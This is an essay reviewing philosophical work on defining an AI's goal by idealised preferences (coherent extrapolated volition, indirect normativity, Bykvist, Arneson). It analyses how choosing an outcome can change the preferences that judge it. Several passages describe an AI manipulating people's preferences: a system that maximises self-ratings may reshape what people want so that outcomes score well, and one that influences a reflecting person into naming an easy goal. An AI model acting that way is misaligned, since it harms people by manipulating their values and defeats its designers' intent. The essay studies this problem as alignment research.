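# Preference stability and feedback when an AI's goal is defined by idealised preferences

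## Background: defining an AI's goal by what an idealised agent would prefer

An AI that acts on its own for long periods needs a standard for telling better results from worse ones. Its designers could write the standard as a list of rules, or have the AI do whatever people ask. Other proposals define the AI's goal indirectly, as whatever people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected for longer. Moral philosophers worked with this idea for decades before anyone applied it to machines, and they had already found some of its problems.

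An *outcome* (or *option*) is one of the possible futures the AI can bring about. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers more. An *idealised agent* is a hypothetical version of a person who knows more, reasons better and has reflected longer. The *evaluator* is the idealised agent whose utility function is used to judge the outcomes. One person can have many idealised versions, so a proposal has to specify which of them is the evaluator. For example, a woman may rank outcomes differently after fifty years of reflection in a monastery than after fifty years in politics.

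### Why not rules, and why not present wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a well-known case against giving an AI a list of rules. Suppose that human values are a sum of hundreds of separate parts. Designers who write ten rules for an AI capture at most ten of these parts, and each only roughly. A powerful AI then pursues those ten and disregards the rest. For instance, it might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

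Lengthening the list helps less than one might hope. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves. The list starts with life, consciousness, health and pleasure and has more than 25 other items, but it is surely still incomplete. A list also keeps its author's opinions fixed. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) also starts from the difficulty of specifying human values, and recommends that machine ethics look to theories of ideal preference.

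Present wishes fail for a different reason. They rest on beliefs that may be false. Loeb (1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink what is in a glass, but would stop wanting it if he learned that the glass held poison. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, since Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

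Fred's case is easy because he wants the diamond throughout, and correcting his beliefs changes only which box he picks. He will be satisfied if he gets box B, and if he gets box A he will wish he had chosen B. A better-informed Fred beforehand and the real Fred afterwards would therefore both choose box B. Much of the appeal of idealised preferences comes from cases like this one, but they are a poor guide to cases where getting the box would change what Fred wants.

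Arbital rejects the idea of telling the AI to predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that. The AI's own actions would affect what people came to think, and if the AI did nothing, people might by then have wrecked their own minds while trying to make themselves blissful. A proposal therefore has to specify which changes of mind count as improvements. Arbital suggests those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

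### Ideal advisors in ethics

Philosophers arrived at idealised preferences by asking what makes something good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested one kind of answer, which John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton advanced. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" views. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that on these views, what is good for me is what my fully informed self would want me to pursue.

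Railton's 1986 account idealises a single person. The idealised agent has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and he makes no errors of fact or of reasoning about means to his ends. On this account, a person's good is what his idealised self would want his actual self to want in the actual self's situation. Rosati points out that the idealised self must know what it would be like to live each of the person's possible lives, because only then can he compare lives that otherwise seem to have no common measure.

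In the 1990s, Michael Smith sought to explain reasons for action more than welfare. He idealises the agent's rationality and considers what the idealised agent would advise. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson, 1997) summarises this "advice model" as the view that what we have reason to do is what we would advise ourselves to do if we were rational.

Nobody can carry out these procedures, but the philosophers' accounts do not require anyone to. Rosati notes that they supply a standard of our good even if we cannot use it when we choose. An AI designer, however, needs something that a machine can at least approximate. A comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates this with chess. Telling a chess program to make good moves is no use, but a computable test for whether a position is won gives it something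 to search for, even if it can never search far enough to play perfectly. Ideal advisor theories attract AI researchers because "add true beliefs and let the person think for longer" sounds like a specification that a machine could approximate in the same way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), idealises everyone now alive as a group. It imagines that people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further in one another's company, so the process includes their arguments and influence on each other. The AI would do this by modelling how a person makes decisions and then altering the model. In the simplest case, given in a comment on LessWrong, an accurate model predicts that someone will drink a glass of bleach he mistakes for water. If the AI replaces his beliefs about the glass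 with its own more accurate ones and reruns the model, the modelled person chooses the water.

Yudkowsky names three ways the result can be messy. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person wants. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to today's person. The AI should act where extrapolated people agree strongly and without much spread or muddle. This differs from a majority vote because a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

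Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant to find out what humanity would want to run next rather than to produce a plan for the future. The next step could be a revised CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, and the programmers should not force an answer out of it.

### Indirect normativity

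Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* covers CEV and related proposals. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom discussed the approach in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but the term is older. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which credits the term to Bostrom.

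Christiano's formalisation idealises one person. It takes a mathematical model of that person's brain and places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and as much time as reflection requires. Whatever utility function the person eventually settles on becomes the AI's goal. The definition makes sense even if nobody runs the process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is definite but would be very hard to compute. The hope is that a capable AI could estimate what the person would conclude.

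Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. One worry about even his limited claim was that the AI might influence the hypothetical person into naming a goal that is easy to achieve.

The mathematics is short. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's writings on AI control, the utility of a possible world w is

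U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI should take the action a that maximises E[U(w) | do(a)], the average utility of the worlds that might follow from a, weighted by probability. The AI will not know U exactly, so it also has to average over its guesses about where the reflection would end.

Christiano also suggests that the reflecting person could judge actions directly, by a function U′(a), and work out during reflection which beliefs and decision theory to use. One of his reasons is that possible worlds are enormous objects, and to evaluate them we might have to "become very different people than we are today". Reflection itself can therefore change the person doing it, whatever happens in the outside world, which is awkward for a procedure justified entirely by the claim that the preferences it finds are ours.

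### The conditional fallacy

Each of these proposals defines a fact about actual people by what would happen under a condition that does not hold. Such definitions are prone to a mistake that Shope (1978) described in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. The person giving the definition overlooks that meeting the condition would alter the fact being defined. Shope took his main examples from theories of knowledge, but he also found the mistake in Rawls's definition of "good" and in some ideal-observer theories, which define moral claims by the reactions of an ideally placed spectator.

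A woman who has just moved to Finland and speaks no Finnish clearly has a reason to take lessons. Suppose we define her reasons as whatever she would be moved to do if she were fully informed. Idealising her in this way removes the ignorance that gives her a reason to take lessons, since her fully informed self already knows Finnish and would not enrol. The definition therefore implies that the real woman has no reason to enrol either.

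The standard reply is that the ideal self should advise the actual self rather than serve as her example. The fluent version of the woman would tell the actual one, who cannot read her own lease, to take the lessons. Smith prefers his advice model to the "example model" for this kind of reason. Railton's account already includes this idea, since the informed self has wishes about what the actual self should want in her actual situation.

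Johnson disputes this reply, arguing that the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms. He also argues that the advice model, so far as it really is about advice, no longer captures the internalist requirement it was meant to capture, which ties a person's reasons to what would motivate her if she were rational. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the advice model against Johnson. It argues that an advisor who is a more rational version of the agent is so closely tied to the agent's actual psychology that she can only give reasons internal to that agent.

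Tubert's defence works well for ethics, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a powerful AI to act on the advisor's verdicts. If the advice depends on the actual person's psychology, whatever changes that psychology can change the advice. This hardly matters in the case of Finnish lessons, because the woman already exists with her current tastes, and a term of lessons is unlikely to make her ideal self regret taking them. But an AI that chooses between whole futures also affects which tastes people will have. If the designers idealise the people who live in the chosen future, different futures may have different evaluators. The advice model prevents idealisation from changing the facts about the actual person, but it leaves open what to do when acting on the advice changes the advisor.

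Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that CEV relies on predictions of what people will value and regret, while its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He wrote that he was still working on the order of evaluation, to prevent an "infinite recursion". He ruled out circular definitions but allowed repeated ones, such as asking what a person would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then putting the same question to the wiser person who results, and continuing until the answers stop changing. Nothing guarantees that they will stop. Yudkowsky also accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion.

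The LessWrong entry on extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right bases the standard on the mind a person has at a given moment. On this view, if a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right; your new self would want something other than what is right. This is a plausible account of the word "right", but an AI's designers still have to decide whose minds to consult, and as of when.

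Two cases from Yudkowsky show why the decision is hard to avoid. His illustration of muddle is a person who will not want a banana tomorrow if he gets one, but will complain indignantly if he does not. More information about bananas does not help an AI decide whether to give him one. The other case, in the comment on LessWrong, is heroin. A version of Yudkowsky addicted to the drug would think it an excellent idea, but he does not want that predictable enthusiasm to count as a reason for supplying it. In both cases, the choice affects the evaluation that is supposed to guide it. Either choice about the banana makes the person want the opposite, while supplying the heroin makes him approve of having received it.

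## How choosing an outcome can change the preferences that selected it

Some notation makes it easier to see what the heroin and banana cases have in common. The evaluator produced by an outcome w is the idealised version of the person who would exist if w came about, and u_w(x) is the score that evaluator gives to outcome x. For the woman who might spend fifty years in a monastery or in politics, u_monastery(politics) is the score that her idealised monastic self gives to the political life. u_0 denotes the evaluator who exists before the choice.

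There is *feedback* when u_w differs from one w to another, because the evaluation then depends on the choice it is meant to guide. The *self-rating* of w is u_w(w), the score w gets from the evaluator it produces. An outcome w is a *stable option* if

u_w(w) ≥ u_w(x) for every available outcome x.

In words, w still ranks first, or ties for first, under the preferences that would exist if w came about. Without feedback, this holds trivially because there is only one utility function.

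The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares preferences that depend on outcomes to a measuring rod whose length changes with the length of the table it measures. He suspects economists held on to the assumption of fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want. He also thinks such a rod can still be useful to someone who knows how it changes.

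### Three senses of "stable"

Preferences can be stable in the sense that they last. Mariqueo-Russell uses the word this way in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, when discussing theories on which a person's well-being depends on her desires. The theories he considers weigh a desire by its average strength and how long the person holds it, so a passing whim counts for less than a lifelong wish.

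Preferences can also be stable in the sense that they contain no cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a cycle with a stamp collector who prefers the first of three stamps to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. She will pay ten cents for any swap she likes, so a dealer can trade her from the first stamp to the third, then to the second, then back to the first. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a forum post on controlling AI, argues that an agent open to this kind of exploitation is under pressure to modify itself until its behaviour fits a utility function. The post adds that this might not be the utility function it roughly followed before.

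In this section, an option is stable in the sense defined above if it is still endorsed after the choice. This sense is independent of the other two. A religious convert may change nearly all her preferences and be glad that she converted, so conversion is a stable option even though her preferences did not last. The stamp collector may keep the same preferences all her life, but she has no stable option because there is always another stamp she would rather have. A person whose preferences are free of cycles at every moment can still regret whatever she chooses, as the marriage case below shows.

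### An example with three options

Suppose that an AI can bring about A, B or C, and that the evaluators score the options like this:

| Evaluator | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice (u_0) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Produced by A (u_A) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Produced by B (u_B) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Produced by C (u_C) | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The evaluator before the choice ranks A first. But if the AI brings about A, the person's idealised self will give B a score of 8 and A only 4, so A is unstable. B is stable because the evaluator it produces gives 6 to B, 5 to A and 2 to C. C is also stable because its evaluator gives 10 to C, 2 to B and 1 to A.

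A natural repair is to repeat the evaluation. The AI finds the option that the current evaluator ranks top, supposes that this option came about, consults the evaluator that the option would produce, and repeats. Starting from u_0, the procedure moves to A, then to B, where it stays. This resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion of putting a question to wiser and wiser versions of a person until the answers stop changing. But if the procedure starts at C, it stays at C, and no other starting point leads there because every other evaluator ranks C last.

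Stability therefore rules out A but does not decide between B and C. One possible reason to favour B is that the procedure reaches it from people's current preferences. However, this reason gives special standing to the present evaluator, which prefers A, although the evaluators produced by A, B and C all rank B above A.

It is also not obvious that A's instability counts against A. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Bykvist (2007) wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and he wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. If he does become lazy and stops caring about his health, his earlier self will see this as a failing and not as a reason to revise the wish. In the table, the evaluator produced by A is as well informed as the one before the choice, so ignorance cannot explain their disagreement. Someone who favours A on principle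 could still say that A is right and that living in A would, sadly, make people lose sight of this.

Whether an option is stable depends only on the order of the scores within each row, so multiplying every score in the bottom row by a hundred would leave the same options stable. But comparing C's self-rating of 10 with B's self-rating of 6 requires assuming that two different evaluators use the same scale.

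Cases with more than one stable option are familiar outside AI. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses, so either choice is stable. He can predict that he will be content with either decision, but this does not help him choose.

Von Weizsäcker's theory covers preferences that behave in this way. He calls preferences *adaptive* when people tend to resist a change but, once it has happened, settle into the new position and resist leaving it. He proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet some technical conditions (continuity, wanting more rather than less, and a regularity condition), a series of steps can never return to its starting point when each step is an improvement by the preferences held at the time. If the list of options is finite, a path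 of such improvements must therefore end at a stable option, one ranked top by the preferences held there. Von Weizsäcker also discusses cases in which the stopping point depends on the consumer's initial preferences, and he thinks that such a consumer is very likely to end up at a point that is best only among nearby options.

It is an open question how far real preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker hypothesises that psychologists will find adaptation to be a general feature of human behaviour. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, models consumers whose preferences depend on experience and finds that their choices can cycle or vary with no repeating pattern. He offers this as an explanation for both ordinary variety in what people buy and addictive binges.

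### When no option is stable

Bykvist's other example is a person wondering whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that her own does not live up to them, and prefer being unmarried. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and prefer being married. Bykvist gives numbers for a case of this type, where a positive score means that she favours a life, a negative score that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral:

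| Evaluator | Score for being married | Score for being single |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by marrying | −2 | 0 |
| Produced by staying single | 8 | 6 |

Neither option is stable. If she keeps re-evaluating, she will marry, divorce and remarry without end. Her preferences are consistent at each point, and a dealer could not exploit either version of her by offering trades. The cycle arises only because each choice changes her preferences so that she favours the other option.

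Dalton and Ghosal (2008), in *Behavioural Decisions and Welfare*, present a model that covers both of Bykvist's examples. In the model, a person's action determines a "preference parameter", which might be her aspirations, her self-esteem or the reference point against which she measures gains and losses. One kind of decision-maker anticipates this effect and chooses among pairs of an action and the preferences it will produce. Another kind takes her present preferences as given and picks the action they rank highest. For her, a solution is an action that ranks highest under the preferences it produces, which is the same requirement as stability. Dalton and Ghosal give one example with two such solutions, like the career choice, and another with none, like the marriage case.

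Even in the example with no stable choice, a decision-maker who anticipates the effect has a best choice. She ranks "married, with a married person's preferences" against "single, with a single person's preferences" and takes the better pair. An AI could be designed to anticipate the effect too, but the model assumes that the person already has a ranking of such pairs. In the marriage case, it is unclear whose ranking this would be. The single evaluator and the married evaluator may well rank the pairs differently, so we would still have to choose between them, which was the original problem.

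### Bykvist's inconsistency argument

The person has no stable option, and Bykvist argues that it is also difficult to say that one of the two lives is better for her. When preferences change with the outcome, two ideas about well-being that seem to belong together contradict each other.

The argument needs a case slightly different from marriage. Call the two lives X and Y. The evaluator produced by X gives X a score of 0 and Y a score of −2. The evaluator produced by Y gives X a score of 8 and Y a score of 6. The premises are these:

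1. *World-Bound Well-Being.* A life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it when living it.
2. *Dominance.* If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she was living, then the preferred life is better for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than a life that is good for her.
4. A person could have the preferences just described.

X is not good for her, because when living X she is neutral about it. Y is good for her, because when living Y she favours it. So, by premise 3, X is not better for her than Y. But she prefers X to Y in both lives (0 to −2 when living X, 8 to 6 when living Y), so Dominance implies that X is better for her. The contradiction depends only on the order of the scores and whether they are positive, not on how strongly one self feels compared with the other.

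X is also the only stable option in this case. So even an option that is uniquely stable and ranked top by both evaluators can leave the person indifferent when she gets it. Dalton and Ghosal give an example with the same structure, in which both sets of preferences favour one action, but the person does better with the other action and the preferences that come with it.

Dominance does not apply to the marriage case, because no preference survives in both lives. A 2010 version of the argument does apply. It keeps the idea that a person's desires determine what is good for her, but replaces Dominance with the premise that she must prefer what is better for her. On the numbers above, being single is good for her (she would give it 6) and being married is not (she would give it −2), so being single is better. She must therefore rank the single life higher while she is living it, but as a single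 person she ranks marriage higher, giving it 8.

Each way out gives up something different.

**Idealising** means rejecting premise 4, on the grounds that ignorant or confused people may have such preferences but idealised agents never would. If this worked, it would rescue most proposals for giving an AI an indirect goal. In reply, Bykvist first points out that, as with Tubert's advisor, what an informed person wants still depends on her psychological make-up, which a drastic change of life would alter.

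The defender can add more information, such as telling a bachelor that he would not favour being married if he were married. He may well conclude that there is no point in marrying, which brings his preference into line with that of his married self. Bykvist accepts that this works when someone wants a thing only if he will go on wanting it. But personal ideals are typically not conditional in this way. A bachelor who thinks marriage is sacred does not think its value depends on whether he will enjoy it, so telling him about his future feelings does not correct any mistake in his ideal.

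One could force agreement by definition, for instance by saying that fully idealised agents want only what is objectively desirable. Bykvist observes that the idealised preferences are then redundant, because the person's good is simply whatever is objectively desirable. An AI's designers would then have to list what is objectively desirable, which they had hoped to avoid.

**Relativising** drops the assumption that the premises concern what is good or better without qualification. X can be better than Y relative to one set of preferences while Y is good relative to another, without contradiction. But this doesn't tell us which life is better for the person without qualification. An AI that has to bring about one outcome would know how each evaluator ranks the options but still lack a reason to follow any particular evaluator.

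**Using actual preferences** means rejecting premise 1 as stated, since a life now counts as good if the person favours it in the actual world, whether or not she would favour it when living it. The word "actual" can mean two things. If it means whichever world comes about, the standard changes with the choice. The philosopher's life is then best for the man only if he becomes a philosopher. Bykvist objects that the man would need to know what he is going to do before he could work out what he ought to do, which would leave him nothing to deliberate about. In the marriage case, every choice would be wrong. If "actual" instead means our own world, whatever happens later, the standard stays fixed, but it judges a person's possible lives by the preferences of someone who may be very unlike her. This is close to fixing the utility function in advance, which is discussed in its own section below.

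**Comparativism** gives up premise 1 more thoroughly. It denies that lives are good or bad in themselves and keeps only comparisons, so it can hold on to Dominance and say that X is better than Y. Bykvist's counterexample is a person with two possible lives, who would rate both at −20 if she lived the first and both at 20 if she lived the second. She is indifferent between them whichever she is living, so a comparativist has to call them equally good, although she would detest the first and love the second. Both lives also count as stable, since she would not prefer the other while living either one, so stability does not rule out a life she would detest.

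Dominance has a further defect when there are three options. Suppose that the preferences are as follows, with ">" for "preferred to":

- produced by the first life: third > first > second
- produced by the second life: first > second > third
- produced by the third life: second > third > first

The person prefers the first life to the second whichever of the two they are living, and likewise prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. Applying Dominance to each pair gives a cycle in which each life is better than the next. The person's ranking within each life has no cycle, so the cycle comes only from combining the rankings. No life is stable either, and repeated re-evaluation leads from the first life to the third, then to the second, then back to the first.

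Bykvist himself **gives up the second premise**, both Dominance and the premise that replaced it in 2010. He compares the lives by their self-ratings, a rule examined in the section on weighing possible sets of preferences. Under this rule, a life can be better for you even though you would not rank it higher while living it.

### What a lottery achieves

Choosing at random restores a kind of stability to the marriage case. Simplify the numbers so that each evaluator gives her own state 0 and the other state 1. Let the person marry with probability p, and suppose that she scores each state by averaging over the evaluators who might exist, weighted by their probabilities. Then

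score of being married = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

score of being single = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If p is below one half, marriage has the higher score and she should make it more likely, while if p is above one half she should make it less likely. At exactly one half the two states tie, and no other lottery scores higher. A fair coin is therefore a *fixed point*, meaning that the evaluation it determines gives her no reason to exchange it for something else.

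Bykvist's original numbers also give one half, because the married evaluator prefers being single by 2 points and the single evaluator prefers being married by 2 points. Tripling the married evaluator's scores, to −6 and 0, leaves her ranking unchanged but moves the fixed point to a one-in-four chance of marrying. The probability therefore depends on how we compare the scales of two evaluators who will never both exist. The stability of single options did not require such a comparison.

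The coin works because of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any lottery p over a finite list of options, B(p) is the set of lotteries that score highest by the evaluation that p produces. A fixed point is a lottery p that belongs to B(p), and the theorem guarantees that one exists under certain conditions. As *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the theorem, the space of possible choices must be non-empty, convex (any mixture of two choices is also a choice) and compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges). Lotteries over a finite list satisfy all three. The sets B(p) must also be non-empty, closed and convex, and they must depend on p without certain kinds of jump, a condition called upper semicontinuity. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023)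 checks these conditions for agents that randomise over their actions.

For idealised preferences, the conditions amount to assuming that the AI can choose lotteries, that a lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, and that the evaluation changes smoothly as the probabilities change. The averaging ensures that a mixture of two best lotteries is also best.

The last assumption can easily fail. Suppose a person has perfectionist standards when her chance of marrying is one half or more, and relaxed standards when it is lower. Her best choice is to stay single for certain under the perfectionist standards and to marry for certain under the relaxed ones. No lottery is then a fixed point, because her preferences flip at one half, where the two options would otherwise have balanced.

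*Partial Identifiability* uses Kakutani's theorem for agents whose trade-offs between earlier and later rewards shift over time. It looks for a policy in which every action is best given that the agent will keep following that policy. For tasks of bounded length, the paper proves that a non-randomising policy of this kind exists by constructing it state by state. For unbounded tasks, it relies on Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees only a policy that may randomise. The marriage case is like the unbounded tasks in that it has no last evaluator from whom one could work backwards.

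Even if a fixed point exists, a person may never reach it. Someone who begins with a 40% chance of marrying, and always switches to the lottery that currently scores best, will go to 100%, then to 0%, then to 100% again. Learning agents can face a related difficulty when their rewards depend on their own policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about such agents when they learn how valuable each action is. They can settle on a policy only if it is ratifiable, which roughly means that it still looks best to an agent who is following it, and they may fail to settle on the best policy. The loop is similar, although the agent's rewards change rather than its values.

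Lotteries also make the three-option example harder, because an AI that considers them has three fixed points to choose from instead of two. B for certain and C for certain are still fixed points, and the third is a lottery that gives B with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. Averaging the scores from u_B and u_C with these weights gives about 4.67 to both B and C, and about 3.67 to A. The new fixed point is fragile, since a slightly higher chance of B makes B the single best choice.

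The most serious limitation appears when the coin lands. Whether it selects marriage or single life, the person becomes someone who scores the selected option 0 and the other 1, so she wishes it had landed on the other side. Neither possible evaluator gives the average score of one half. That average arises because, in scoring marriage, the calculation gives half the weight to the single evaluator, who will not exist if she marries. If we score each state by the evaluator it produces, every lottery has an expected score of zero, and the fair coin is no better than any other.

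The averaged scores could represent a real person's preferences before the outcome is settled. Dalton and Ghosal show that their model includes certain "psychological games", in which a person's payoff depends on her action and on what others believe she will do. Someone whom everyone thinks equally likely to marry or stay single might well have mixed feelings, and for her the coin toss is an equilibrium until the coin lands. But the designers of an AI want an evaluation that holds in the future the AI brings about, and in that future she is either married or single.

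### When the choice removes the comparison

A choice can also undermine itself by removing the alternative that made the chosen option look good. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, describes Chad, who has to choose between his stable, mundane marriage and a quirky new relationship. When he considers each on its own, he cherishes the marriage, and the new relationship does not appeal to him much. When he compares them, the new relationship looks delightful because the marriage makes it seem so unusual, so he leaves his wife. Without the marriage to compare it to, the new relationship no longer seems especially quirky, and he stops valuing it.

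The mechanism is a contrast effect, a distortion of judgement that psychologists have documented extensively. Jian's other example is a snob who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems expensive enough to him next to a very cheap Kia, but not when he considers it alone. In both examples the rejected option provides the contrast, so rejecting it removes the contrast.

Whether the new relationship counts as unstable depends on what Chad is asked. If he is asked after leaving to compare the two again, the contrast comes back and he still prefers the relationship, so it meets the definition of a stable option. If he is asked only what he thinks of the life he has, he is disappointed. Jian considers the reply that the comparison is therefore consistent and the disappointment irrelevant. He answers that Chad could only keep up his approval by looking back at an option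 he can no longer have, and that the disappointment might show in his choices. Such a person might take a chance to return to something close to his old situation or, if he had chosen a car, to trade it away cheaply.

Requiring consistent preferences does not rule out the problem. Jian adds a third option, losing both partners, which Chad ranks last however he considers it. Chad's comparisons are then complete and free of cycles, with the new relationship at the top, and they can also meet the other standard requirements for a utility function. So an AI could extract a well-behaved utility function from Chad and use it to give him a life he does not want.

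Idealisation should help more here than in the marriage case. Chad misjudges how quirky the relationship is, and idealisation is meant to remove misjudgements. Jian also restricts his argument to people who do not foresee how they will feel after choosing. He grants that if Chad did foresee it, he might compare "keeping the marriage and being glad of it" with "having the new relationship and not caring for it", and choose the marriage. An idealised Chad would foresee it. Jian's reservation is that the recommended choice would then no longer make sense from the point of view of the actual Chad, who sincerely finds the new relationship more attractive. That is a real problem for a theory of what it is rational for Chad to do, but it matters less to an AI's designers, who did not set out to follow people's actual preferences.

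## Outcomes that produce the preferences approving of them

Bykvist avoids his own inconsistency argument by comparing lives by their self-ratings. An AI following this rule would choose the outcome w with the highest u_w(w), which is the rating w gets from the preferences people would have in w. Each outcome is then judged only by the people who would live in it.

The rule does well in some of Bykvist's cases. It recommends staying single, which the person would rate 6 if single, over marrying, which they would rate −2 if married. It also recommends the life the person would love, with a self-rating of 20, over the one with a self-rating of −20, although the stability criterion could not distinguish between them.

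In the three-option table, however, the self-ratings are 4 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the rule selects C, which every evaluator except its own ranks last. C is also stable, so checking whether people would endorse the choice afterwards would not reveal the problem. A high self-rating doesn't guarantee stability either. If A's evaluator scored A at 12 and B at 16, the rule would select A, but the people living in A would prefer B.

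### Improving the outcome or changing the scorer

An AI can raise a self-rating by making the outcome better according to existing standards, or by bringing about people whose standards favour it. For example, C's self-rating is 4 points higher than B's. B's evaluator scores B at 6 and C at 2, so moving from B to C loses 4 points by that evaluator's standards. Replacing B's evaluator with C's then adds 8 points, because C's evaluator scores C at 10.

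We can also do this sum in the other order. C's evaluator thinks that moving from B to C gains 8 points, and scores B 4 points lower than B's own evaluator does. On this accounting, C is a large improvement and the change of scorer counts against it. So the complaint that the AI "only changed the scorer" is correct by B's standards and wrong by C's. (Both sums assume that the two evaluators use the same scale, which is a problem of its own.)

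Changing the evaluator is often easier than improving what it evaluates. Treating back pain throughout a town takes doctors, equipment and years of work, while persuading the residents not to mind it might take very little. An AI that compares many outcomes will tend to find such shortcuts even if nobody designed it to look for them. An outcome's self-rating is q + g, where q = u_0(w) is the present evaluator's score and g = u_w(w) − u_0(w) is what the change of evaluator adds. If q and g are independent and normally distributed across the available outcomes, and g has three times the standard deviation of q, then g accounts for nine tenths of the variance in self-ratings. On average, only a tenth of the winning outcome's lead over a typical outcome then comes from q. Searching more outcomes increases the lead but leaves this proportion the same.

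An outcome can change the preferences used to judge it without being suspect. For example, parents who pay for piano lessons hope their child will come to enjoy music she would otherwise have ignored. Anyone who objects to C therefore has to explain how it differs from this case.

### Arneson's argument about easy desires

Desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, face the same problem. Arneson (2006), in *Desire Formation and Human Good*, argues that such a theory implies people should form the desires that are easiest to satisfy. The paper opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose frustrated love for Catherine dominates his life long after her death and does great damage to him and others. If only satisfaction counted, he should presumably have developed a passion that was easier to satisfy, such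 as one for long walks.

The argument needs three premises:

1. Satisfying a desire benefits a person, even if she has only just acquired the desire.
2. A person has a self-interested reason to do whatever benefits her most, and this includes forming new desires.
3. Desires that are easy to satisfy usually bring more satisfaction than difficult ones.

Brian Barry suggested that a desire theorist can favour satisfying the desires people already have but be neutral about giving them new ones that will be satisfied. An example from Derek Parfit supports this view. An injection makes a woman wake every morning with a strong desire for a drug, which she can satisfy at once. The injection has no other effect, and it is hard to believe that it does her any good. But introducing a friend to a dish he comes to love does seem to benefit him. A newborn also has a great deal to gain from a long life,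 although she does not yet have most of the desires it would satisfy.

Barry's neutrality is difficult to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want a grandfather clock. Perhaps the hypnosis didn't benefit him, but now that he wants the clock, giving him one surely would. The theory has to count satisfying the desire as a benefit once the man has the desire, but not when the hypnotist is deciding whether to create it.

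On Christoph Fehige's view, an unsatisfied desire makes a person worse off, and satisfying it only removes that harm. Creating a desire and then satisfying it therefore leaves the person no better or worse off than before. The view also implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having existed, and that a life with even one unsatisfied desire is worse. An AI guided by this view would have no reason to create desires in order to satisfy them, but it would have a reason to get rid of unsatisfied ones, and removing a desire may be easier than satisfying it.

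**Premise 2.** Dale Dorsey proposes that a person has a self-interested reason to do something only if it promotes what she wants independently of doing it. The woman in Parfit's example wants the drug only because of the injection, so she has no self-interested reason to accept the injection. This sounds right, but if the injection makes her better off, it is odd that she has no self-interested reason to have it.

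Dorsey's restriction would also affect an AI much more than a person. When a friend chooses a restaurant for you, nearly all your desires are independent of her choice. But when an AI chooses between whole futures, nearly all the desires of the people in them depend on what it chooses. The restriction would leave the AI with little besides the desires people already have, which is close to fixing the utility function in advance.

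Premise 3 is often false in ordinary life. People cannot acquire desires at will, old desires tend to persist alongside new ones, and someone who talks herself into collecting bottle tops may not care much about them. But these are limits on what people can do to themselves, and an AI able to shape a society over several generations might not face them.

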